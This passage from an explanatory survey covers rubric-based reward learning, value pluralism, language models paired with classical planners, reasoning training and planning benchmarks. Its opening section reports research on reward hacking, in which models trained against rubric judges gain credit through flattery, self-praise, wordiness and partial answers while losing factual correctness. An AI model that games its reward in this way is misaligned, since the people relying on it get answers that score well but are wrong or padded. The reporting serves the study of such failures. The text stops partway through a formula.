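Rubrics were partly meant to avoid this by spelling out what a good answer contains. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) scoring its answers against the rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria the judge had just started to mark as met and asked three leading models of early 2026 whether the answers really met them. With the weak judge, the share of these criteria that all three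 models said were not met rose from 39% to 65% in medicine during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. A better judge made these errors about one-seventh as often, so this part of the problem should shrink as judges improve.

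A better judge didn't fix the flaws in the rubric. After a model was trained with the strong judge, the three leading models preferred its medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. On a 1-to-7 scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness and lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

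Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' weighting is the reason. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. A rubric writer can easily list what a letter to the brother should mention, but not every sentence that might hurt him. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only a correlation, because they didn't retrain the model with different weights. All the judges were also language models, which may share some biases.

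Other groups have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the usual exploits, and trains models against judges with planted biases to study how the exploits begin. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses code to check criteria wherever possible, and shows the judge only the material it needs for the rest. *Rubric Dropout* varies the rubric reward during training, so that a fixed template is less likely to earn a high score. These measures reduce errors in the score but leave open what it should measure.

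### Is there one right score to find?

The problem so far has been that the score differs from true quality. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that a single true score exists. They argue that people build their preferences from reasons and values as they go, that these preferences depend on context and change over time, and that some values have no common scale. The sister may care about both being honest with her brother and keeping the peace, but have no rate at which she would trade one for the other.

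The Bradley-Terry formula rules this out, for the same reason that no single utility function fits Thornley's egg and album. Suppose she picks a frank letter and a gentle one equally often, and prefers an improved version of the frank letter to the original 90% of the time. The formula then predicts that she will prefer the improved letter to the gentle one 90% of the time, even if she is still torn between them. More data wouldn't correct this error, because it comes from the form of the model.

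A related problem arises when a reward model pools many people's choices. If 60% of labellers prefer frank letters and 40% prefer gentle ones, the frank letter gets a reward 0.4 higher. A program that maximises this reward will write frank letters for everybody, including the 40% who prefer gentle ones. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) likewise criticises current fine-tuning methods for treating preferences as homogeneous and static.

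Inferring values from choices is also hard because people make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that we can't use behaviour alone to distinguish what people want from the errors they make in pursuing it, even if we favour the simplest explanation. In the extreme case, the same behaviour fits a person who consistently acts against their own preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For a general assistant, they propose standards that suit its role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. These might require the assistant not to lie for the sister or pressure her, and to tell her if a draft sounds harsher than she intends. A developer would probably still write these standards down as a rubric and have a model judge them.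 But the program could treat them as requirements instead of converting honesty into points that a letter's charm could outweigh.

### How far a rough score can go

The usual method can meet part of the objection. A reward model reads the prompt as well as the answer, so its scores can depend on any context the prompt describes. If the sister writes that her brother hates being fussed over, the same draft can get a different score. This fails when the prompt leaves out relevant facts, or when the training comparisons included too few cases like hers. It also doesn't help with values that she herself can't compare.

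The stronger defence is that a score doesn't have to be right about everything to be useful. In the example with the page of apologies, a badly flawed score still raised average quality from 0.74 to 0.84 when it chose among four drafts. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much a limited number of comparisons can achieve. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the average gain over the original model can't exceed

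σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given prompt, and K is the limit on the KL divergence from the original model. If p is 1% and K is large, 100 comparisons allow a gain of at most 1.5σ, 10,000 allow 3.3σ and a million allow 4.5σ. Much of the possible benefit therefore comes from the first few thousand comparisons. The formula also implies that K should grow only with the logarithm of M, because a model that moves further from the original than its data can support gains nothing and may get worse.

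Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain followed the predicted curve closely, even when random noise had reversed about a third of the labels. But they found each best gain by stopping when the gold score peaked, and a developer without a gold model has to guess where that peak is.

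For the letter, stopping the search early is easy. The model can write five drafts, a rough score can eliminate the two worst, and the sister can choose among the other three. Her knowledge of her brother makes her choice more reliable than the reward model's score, and she doesn't have to say how much honesty is worth. A search through 10,000 drafts would need a score that was accurate for even the strangest of them, and no current method can guarantee that.

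## Can a language model state the problem and a classical planner solve it?

A developer can use a language model to state the problem for an unmodified classical planner, rather than putting the model inside a tree search. The planner does all the searching, and its guarantees still hold for the problem it receives. This has worked well for problems with definite rules and a definite goal.

### From words to a planning language

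Most classical planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues published in 1998. It describes actions as STRIPS did, by their preconditions and effects. A *domain file* holds the actions, and a *problem file* lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. In Blocksworld, for example, the domain file describes lifting block x off block y like this:

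```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (arm-empty) (clear ?x) (on ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (arm-empty)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (on ?x ?y))))
```

A block is clear if it has nothing on top of it and the robot isn't holding it.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, gave GPT-4 a problem with five blocks in a single tower. From the bottom up, the blocks are b1, b2, b4, b3 and b5. The goal is to have b4 on b1, b1 on b2, and b3 on b5. A correct problem file needs only a few lines:

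```
(:objects b1 b2 b3 b4 b5)
(:init (on-table b1) (on b2 b1) (on b4 b2) (on b3 b4) (on b5 b3)
       (clear b5) (arm-empty))
(:goal (and (on b4 b1) (on b1 b2) (on b3 b5)))
```

When GPT-4 planned the moves itself, it put block b3 on b5 and later tried to put b2 on b5 too, which the rules forbid. LLM+P has GPT-4 write the problem file instead and passes the file to a planner. GPT-4's first file left out the fact that b1 is on the table, and wrote "empty" where the domain file has "arm-empty". Either mistake makes the problem unsolvable, because the robot can't pick up b1 unless the file lists it as on the table, and can't do anything without "arm-empty".

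GPT-4 wrote the file correctly once the prompt included a similar problem and its PDDL. The planner returned a plan of six moves: b5 to the table, b3 onto b5, b4 to the table, b2 to the table, b1 onto b2, and b4 onto b1. In the last step of LLM+P, the language model translates the plan into English.

Liu and colleagues tested 20 problems in each of seven domains, using domain files written by people. The table counts every correct plan, whether or not it was the shortest.

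| Domain | GPT-4 alone | Tree of Thoughts | LLM+P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Grippers (carrying objects between rooms) | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 5% | 90% |
| Tyreworld (changing tyres) | 15% | 0% | 90% |
| Storage (moving crates) | 25% | 0% | 85% |
| Termes (building towers) | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

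Tree of Thoughts usually exceeded the 200-second limit because it called GPT-4 at every node. LLM+P also hit this limit when it had to find the shortest plan, which lowered its score from 100% to 20% in Barman and from 90% to 10% in Tyreworld. Without the worked example in the prompt, LLM+P solved nothing. Most of its other failures came from faulty problem files. In Floortile, for example, GPT-4 left out which tiles were connected.

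PDDL can also express costs, which gives the planner a simple explicit utility function. Liu and colleagues asked a home robot to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away an empty soup can. GPT-4 wrote a problem file that included the distances between the places and an instruction to minimise the total. In the planner's solution, the robot threw away the can on its way to the pantry, at a cost of 22. In GPT-4's own plan, the robot took the bottle to the pantry first and went back for the can, at a cost of 31.

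### Larger problems

Translating a problem for a planner is easier than solving it, and the gap widens as problems grow. With n blocks, the number of possible "x is on y" facts grows with the square of n, while the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both tasks in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, using Blocksworld problems with 5 to 100 blocks. When three models planned by themselves, none solved more than 20% of the 30-block problems. When they translated instead, Google's Gemini 3 Flash made no mistakes even at 100 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older and weaker model, stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks but fell to 30% at 100. Giving it the description one sentence at a time raised its 100-block score to 100%.

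These figures measure only the translation. The classical planner often timed out or crashed on large files, such as those for 100 blocks, so Jiang and colleagues compared each file with a correct one and counted an exact match as a success.

They also point out that the usual test problems are unrealistically easy to translate, because each phrase in the description corresponds to one line of PDDL. A warehouse manager might instead write that there are 10,000 crates and all the even-numbered ones are in one stack, which would take tens of thousands of lines of PDDL. Jiang and colleagues therefore had the models write a short Python program that generates the problem file, since a loop over the even numbers takes as many tokens for 10,000 crates as for ten.

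With this method, the two stronger models handled every problem size in four domains. It is less clear how much they needed it, because the paper's introduction reports that even the best models' accuracy fell by more than half when they wrote the files directly, while its results section describes them as robust. In one domain, which involves serving sandwiches to children, direct translation still succeeded on 80% to 90% of problems with 300 children and broke down only at 1,000. The method more clearly reduced computation. On complex problems in two of the domains, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 1.5 to nearly 4 times as many reasoning tokens when it wrote the file directly.

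### Heuristics written by a language model

A language model can also help speed up the planner if the planner is the bottleneck. General-purpose heuristics make little use of what is specific to a domain. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked language models to write a heuristic for each domain as a Python function. The prompt contained the domain file, two example problems, and heuristics for two other domains. The researchers sampled 25 functions per domain, tried each on training problems, and kept the one that solved the most.

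For Blocksworld, DeepSeek R1 wrote a function that adds 1 for every misplaced block and 2 for every block on top of it. In the five-block problem above, b1 is misplaced with four blocks on top and adds 9, b4 has two on top and adds 5, and b3 has one on top and adds 3. The total estimate is 17, but the shortest plan takes 12 actions (six moves, each a lift and a placement). Because the heuristic can overestimate, it isn't admissible, and even A* couldn't guarantee the shortest plan with it. Corrêa and colleagues wanted any working plan, and used a greedy search that always extends the state with the lowest estimate.

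The heuristics were tested on 720 problems in eight domains, with 30 minutes for each. Many were far larger than the training problems. The largest Blocksworld problem had 488 blocks, compared with 29 in training.

| Planner and heuristic | Problems solved, of 720 |
| --- | --- |
| Pyperplan, no heuristic | 120 |
| Pyperplan, FF (a standard general heuristic) | 243 |
| Pyperplan, written by Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 305 |
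| Pyperplan, written by DeepSeek R1 | 373 |
| Fast Downward, FF | 295 |
| Fast Downward, best general heuristic tested | 324 |
| Fast Downward, heuristic learned separately for each domain | 371 |

Pyperplan is a slow teaching program written in Python, while Fast Downward is a highly optimised planner written in C++. R1's functions more than made up for Pyperplan's slowness. Generating all 200 of them cost about $6. Results varied by domain. In Spanner, R1's heuristic solved 70 of 90 problems, while FF solved 30 with either planner. In Floortile, R1's heuristic solved only 4, while FF solved 10 in Pyperplan and 12 in Fast Downward.

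Providing the search heuristic is one of the safest uses of a language model in a classical system. A bad heuristic can slow the search or stop it from finding a plan in time, but it can't make the planner accept an illegal plan, because the planner still checks every action against the domain file.

### Checking plans instead of making them

A planner can use only what its language can express, and some requirements of a holiday or a space mission are hard to put into PDDL. Writing a program that checks one requirement is often easier than writing a planner that handles them all. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) bases its design on this difference. The language model proposes a complete plan, and a set of critics examines it. *Hard critics* check requirements such as legal actions or a budget. *Soft critics* judge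 matters such as style, and may also be language models. A controller collects the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The system returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it.

GPT-4 alone solved about 34% of 600 Blocksworld problems. With feedback from VAL, a standard plan checker, on the errors in each attempt, its success rate rose to 82% within 15 rounds. It reached 70% on Logistics, a package-transport domain, but only about 10% on a version of Blocksworld with misleading names for everything. The names make no difference to a classical planner, but with them GPT-4 rarely produced a plausible plan. Checkers such as VAL guarantee that a returned plan meets their requirements, but they can't guarantee that the model will ever generate one.

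For travel planning, Kambhampati and colleagues turned requirements such as the budget and a variety of attractions into critics that check each plan. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the best earlier method met every requirement in 0.7% of cases, and theirs did so in only about 4%.

Kambhampati and colleagues insist that the hard critics come from outside the language model. In an earlier experiment on colouring graphs, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers than when it gave a single answer, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. A model newer than this 2023 one might judge better, but its approval still wouldn't prove an answer correct. They also concede that a classical planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient than their loop on problems it can solve.

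Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' standards for an assistant could work as hard critics, though only where a program can check them.

### Writing the search program once

LLM+P needs a person to write the domain file. In *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024), the language model wrote the rules instead, as two Python functions. The *successor function* takes a state and returns every state reachable in one action, and the *goal test* checks whether a state satisfies the goal. An ordinary breadth-first search then used these functions to look for a plan, trying all one-step plans, then all two-step plans and so on. A person read the code and told the model about any mistakes.

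In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues (2026) replaced that person with automatic tests. In the Game of 24, the goal test must accept a state that contains only the number 24 and reject one that contains 24 and 1. Each successor must have exactly one number fewer than the state before it. One model's successor function turned 1, 1, 4 and 6 into 6 and 5, which skips a step, so the program sent the model this example and asked for a correction. Other tests check whether the function leaves out any legal successors. People still have to write the test cases, but they don't have to read the code.

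The table gives the average number of calls to the model for each kind of problem, however many puzzles the finished program then solves.

| Problem | Automatic tests, GPT-4o | Automatic tests, GPT-4o-mini | Human feedback, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 3.4 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| Small crosswords | 5.8 | 9.6 | 3.8 |
| Blocksworld | 2.0 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| Logic questions | 2.6 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
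| Sokoban (pushing boxes through a maze) | 2.2 | 6.4 | not tested |

Cao and colleagues report accuracy at or near 100% on all five. An earlier method that called GPT-4 during the search needed about 100,000 calls for the 1,362 puzzles in the Game of 24 set, or about 73 per puzzle, according to VentureBeat's *AutoToS makes LLM planning fast, accurate and inexpensive*. Using the earlier estimate of 280 calls per game for Tree of Thoughts, the total would be about 380,000. On either count, writing the program once saves nearly all of the calls.

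The saving depends on the rules fitting in a short program. Breadth-first search is also slow on large problems because it has no heuristic to guide it. Corrêa and colleagues suggest adding one like theirs, so that a language model would write both the rules and the heuristic.

### Programs that maximise expected utility

So far, the planners have mostly pursued a goal through actions with certain outcomes. DeLLMa, which Ollie Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the expected utility formula to decisions under uncertainty. The language model lists the unknown facts that matter to a decision, such as next year's fruit prices, and rates how likely each possible value is with phrases such as "very likely", which the program converts into probabilities. The program uses these probabilities to sample possible futures, pairs the futures with the available actions, and has the model rank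 the pairs. It then applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the rankings to estimate a utility for each pair, averages the utilities for each action, and picks the action with the highest average.

The researchers tested DeLLMa on choosing a fruit to plant, using a government farming report, and on choosing a share to buy, using past prices. They counted a choice as correct if it turned out to be the most profitable, and reported up to 40% higher accuracy than competing methods. The evidence is weaker than the number of tests suggests. The 120 fruit problems covered every possible set of two or more fruits from a list of seven, so a single correct ranking of the seven would have answered all of them. A bad decision can also turn out to be the most profitable because of one year's prices.

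A further weakness of DeLLMa is that it infers utilities from rankings of guaranteed outcomes, which don't show how much more the model values one outcome than another. Suppose a model always prefers $1,000 to $100, and $100 to nothing. Its rankings are the same whether it values $100 a tenth as much as $1,000 or nine tenths as much. But it should prefer an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a guaranteed $100 in the first case, and the guaranteed $100 in the second. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method distinguishes these cases by using preferences between gambles. With DeLLMa's rankings, the size of the fitted gaps between utilities depends on which outcomes the program happened to compare and how erratic the model's answers were.

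Cicero, which Meta announced in 2022, had a much better utility function because it played a game. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. Cicero's planning engine predicted what each player would do from the board and the conversations, and chose moves by a rule of the same form as the solution for KL-penalised training:

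π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp( Q(a) / λ )

Here τ(a) is the probability that a human player would make move a, Q(a) is the move's expected result, and λ sets how closely Cicero follows human habits. A player who ignored those habits would be a poor partner in an alliance. The engine then passed the intended moves to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which wrote messages to match them. Other programs filtered out messages that were nonsensical or likely to hurt Cicero's position.

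In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored 25.8% on average, more than twice the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games in 2024 and found that Cicero consistently outplayed people, but more through strategy than persuasion. Most of its success came from the planning engine. Unlike most negotiators, Cicero had to predict only what the other six players would do, because the game's rules determined how any set of moves would change the board and who was winning.

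### The world model as the main obstacle

These guarantees hold only for the problem as written, and a translation can leave out something that matters. Some omissions are easy to notice because they make the problem unsolvable, which a planner can report. This happened when GPT-4 left out the fact that b1 was on the table. A missing goal is more dangerous, because the planner then solves an easier problem and returns a plan that looks correct. In Jiang and colleagues' analysis of Qwen's errors, 57% of the files had missing goals and 14% had missing starting facts.

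Kambhampati and colleagues propose that a language model draft the domain file and an expert correct it once, after which the file can be reused for every problem in that domain. This is practical for a warehouse, where the same few actions recur all day, but a general assistant has to handle new domains all the time.

The alternative is to let the language model predict the result of each action during the search, as RAP does. Small errors then add up. If each prediction is right with probability p and the errors are independent, n predictions in a row are all right with probability pⁿ. For 50 steps, that is about 61% when p = 99% and about 8% when p = 95%. A 90% chance of getting all 50 right requires p to be about 99.8%. Real errors are rarely independent, and some don't affect the plan, so these figures only show how quickly reliability can fall.

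A system can avoid much of this by taking one step, observing the result, and planning again from there. It then only needs to predict the near future correctly. But it can't undo a step that makes the goal unreachable. In the Spanner domain, an agent walks down a one-way corridor, collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the far end. If it passes a spanner it needs, it can't go back for it, even if it notices the mistake.

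When a world model is written as code, errors don't build up with the length of the plan, because a program with the right rule applies it as correctly at the fiftieth step as at the first. A program with a wrong rule makes the same mistake every time the rule applies. For example, one of Qwen's programs for the sandwich problem started the groups of children at the first child, although the description had shifted the groups by one, so it sent the child at each boundary to the wrong table. Such mistakes are easier to find and correct than occasional errors in a language model's predictions, because they recur whenever somebody runs the program.

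WorldCoder, which Hao Tang and colleagues described in 2024, writes a Python program to explain what it has observed in a simple simulated world, and revises the program when a prediction is wrong. In 2025 Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea to games. A language model read a game's rules and some records of play, then wrote code to determine the legal moves, their results and the winner. MCTS used this code to choose moves. In nine of ten games, the system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves. Four of the ten games were invented for the test, so the model couldn't have learned them from its training data.

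In these cases somebody could check the code against written rules or compare its predictions with what happened next. The tests for the Game of 24 need only a few states whose successors everyone agrees on. Nobody could run such tests on a program that predicts the brother's reaction to a refusal, because his sister can send him only one reply to this request.

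## Why have developers trained models to reason instead of adding a search program?

DeepSeek couldn't make tree search work over text, partly because it had no reliable way to define small reasoning steps or score them. It had much more success training the model to write its reasoning as one continuous text. A program checks only the final answer, and training makes texts that ended in a correct answer more probable, so no one has to define or score the steps. OpenAI had released an earlier reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but kept its method secret, so DeepSeek's account is some of the best public evidence of why a developer chose this kind of training over search.

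### Rewarding only the answer

DeepSeek tried the method in its purest form on an experimental model called R1-Zero. It started from a pretrained model and skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples, because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each answer's reward r was then compared with the rest of the group:

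A = (r − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring the reward for correct formatting. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an A of 1.73 and each wrong one has an A of −0.58. If only one is right, its A is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

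Training can lead a model to check its work and backtrack, even if developers don't define these behaviors or reward them directly. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 30% of its solutions, and rereading a solution fixes half of those mistakes. Solutions that include a check are then right 85% of the time instead of 70%. These solutions get more reward on average, so training makes checking more common.

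DeepSeek reports this kind of change in R1-Zero, whose answers grew steadily longer during training as it increasingly reviewed its work and tried other approaches. In one problem, an intermediate version squared an equation twice, reached an awkward fourth-degree equation, wrote "Wait, wait", and started over. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Both accuracy and length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, which gave the model more room to try different approaches.

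Unlike tree search over text, this training does not require anyone to divide the reasoning into steps, merge different wordings of one idea, or estimate the value of an unfinished solution. It still depends on a verifier, so it suits mathematics and code much better than the letter to the brother. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

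### Search written out as text

R1-Zero learned to backtrack without being shown how, but a model can also learn this from examples. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through a small case, making 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The search first tries 2 × 5 = 10, but the 3 must also be used, and combining it with the 10 gives 13 or 7. It goes back, tries 2 × 3 = 6, and gets stuck again. Then it tries 2 + 3 = 5, followed by 5 + 5 = 10. A stream of search is the full record of these steps, including the dead ends, written as text.

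Gandhi and colleagues trained one small model on 500,000 such records, produced by simple search programs, and another on only the correct solutions to the same problems. The first model solved 51.3% of new problems and the second 25.7%, even though only 57% of the records the first model learned from ended in a solution. The first model did slightly worse than the average of the search programs, but the programs were given the result of every operation, while the model had to do its own arithmetic and made about two mistakes per record. After further training that rewarded correct solutions, the models solved 36% of a set of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the search programs could solve.

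The same thing is harder to show with a general model. Xiang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on sequences of wrong solutions followed by a right one. It learned to make more attempts at harder problems, averaging 5.84 at the hardest level and 2.45 at the easiest, but its accuracy rose by only 2%. They also examined a published example of o1's reasoning and found that it returned to earlier points and repeated itself, much as a written-out tree search does. They suggested that OpenAI had included examples of search in o1's training, but similar behaviour appeared in R1-Zero, which was given no such examples after pretraining.

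A model that backtracks in its chain of thought can still repeat a failed attempt or overlook a branch, because its only record of the search is the text it has written. A search program keeps an exact list of the states it has visited and can work through all the others.

### Looking ahead without writing anything

Some networks also look ahead internally. The clearest evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built like AlphaZero. Its policy network learns to predict which moves MCTS will visit most, so training condenses the results of many searches into it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested that network without the search program, using about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version didn't.

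The network keeps separate internal activity for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activity for one square with activity from a slightly altered position and measured how much less likely the network became to play the right move. Replacing the activity for the square where the player's next move after that would land was enough, on average, to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important of the remaining squares, excluding those directly involved in the first move or the altered position, would cut it only to about 37%. A simple probe could also read the player's next move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

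This shows that the network represents a future move and uses it, but a search also has to compare alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines of play and handles information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks varies greatly between positions.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model's internal activity represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, which ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". However, a rhyme a few words away is a much easier target than the end of a long plan.

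Internal look-ahead doesn't guarantee a good choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found 8,648 chess puzzles in which the right move was the Leela network's first choice partway through its layers but not at the end. The look-ahead was working normally, but later layers favoured safer moves, and most of these puzzles required a sacrifice. Reducing that preference recovered the right move in 71.7% of cases.

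Leela also has a value function. In 97% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. An outside program that compared the two positions would therefore have corrected nearly all of the mistakes, using information the network already had.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made the best-known general argument about which AI methods succeed. He looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Building in knowledge helps at first, but it becomes a constraint as computation gets cheaper. He cites speech recognition, where statistical methods overtook programs with hand-written information about words and the vocal tract.

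Sutton's argument supports using search as well as training models, since he names "search and learning" as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. His first example is the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. It relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Computer Go later succeeded by combining search with learning.

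His argument counts more clearly against the hand-made parts of a tree search over text, such as a rule that a step ends at a line break or a limit of five branches. In R1-Zero, training could shape how large a step was and when the model turned back. This is a reason to let a system learn how to search, but it doesn't show that a developer should do without a search program, especially for a problem whose steps and rules are already exact.

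### Planning tests from 2023 to 2026

For several years, classical planning problems were the strongest evidence that language models needed outside help. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked, averaged over their domains. GPT-4's success rate on Blocksworld fell from 34% to 4% when they replaced the names of actions and objects with misleading ones. Training GPT-3 on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems raised its score to only 20%.

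A year later, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on PlanBench, a set of planning problems that their group maintains. It solved 97.8% of 600 small Blocksworld problems, and 52.8% when the problems used misleading names, but only 23.6% of problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. It cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 small problems on a personal computer, in about a quarter of a second each.

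By 2026, the best language model could compete with specialised planners on much larger problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since revised to cover newer models) tested both on 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from a planning competition. Some tasks had hundreds of blocks or passengers. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and the VAL checker tested every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and one processor core per task. The table compares the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, with the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

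| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

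The last column shows the results after the researchers replaced every name with a random string, a change that makes no difference to a classical planner. GPT-5 solved 152 tasks, down from 205, while Gemini solved only 14 fewer. GPT-3.5 had solved none even with the ordinary names.

In its reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the renamed domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure. Corrêa and colleagues warn that exposure to similar tasks in training may have helped it there. But its total fell by seven both in those four domains and in the four it never recognised, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

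Gemini's overall lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, two domains with repetitive plans. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156. In Blocksworld, Gemini usually put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. This always works and takes very little search, so Gemini's strength may come partly from good general procedures, which a planner for arbitrary domains doesn't have.

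That procedure can also produce needlessly long plans. The test accepted any valid plan, whatever its length, but Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible. They also stress that the planners ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and often finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips.

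Results for newer models depend heavily on the choice of task. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 hard problems in each of Blocksworld and Grippers, taking about 102 seconds per problem. Fast Downward solved 13 in Blocksworld and 7 in Grippers within a five-minute limit, but the researchers had chosen problems that would strain classical planners. *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (2026) reports that two small GPT-5.4 models, set to low reasoning effort, fell to near 0% on Transport as the problems grew. The larger of the two stayed above 75% on a restricted version of that domain.

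*MindTopo* (2026) tests whether models understand puzzles about mazes, knots and other connected shapes, and separately whether they can solve them. Every model tested did worse on tasks that required planning than on questions about the shapes. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, averaged 59.8% on the planning tasks and 73.4% on the questions. Current models can plan, sometimes very well, but a good score in one domain only weakly predicts a good score in another.

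### Guarantees that training doesn't provide

Given enough time and memory, a complete search finds a plan if one exists, and can prove that none exists by ruling out every possibility. Learned reasoning guarantees neither. When Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals, it correctly labelled 27 as impossible, wrote a full and necessarily wrong plan for 54, and returned an empty plan without explanation for the other 19. Later models may do better, but a model's statement that no plan exists still isn't a proof.

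An outside checker can at least reject bad plans, as in Kambhampati and colleagues' system. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding one to o1 also improved the results.

The best recent result for finding shortest plans comes from having a language model write part of a classical planner. In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a heuristic for each domain and a proof in Lean that the heuristic never overestimates the distance to the goal. A* needs this property to guarantee a shortest plan. The model tested and revised both the heuristic and the proof until it could find no further improvement. Lean then checked the proof, and a separate program rejected any attempt to skip part of it.

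The proof needs two facts. The heuristic must be zero at the goal, and no action may lower it by more than the action's cost. If each action costs 1, a heuristic of 7 therefore can't reach zero in fewer than seven actions. For the lift domain, the model wrote

h = 2W + R + F

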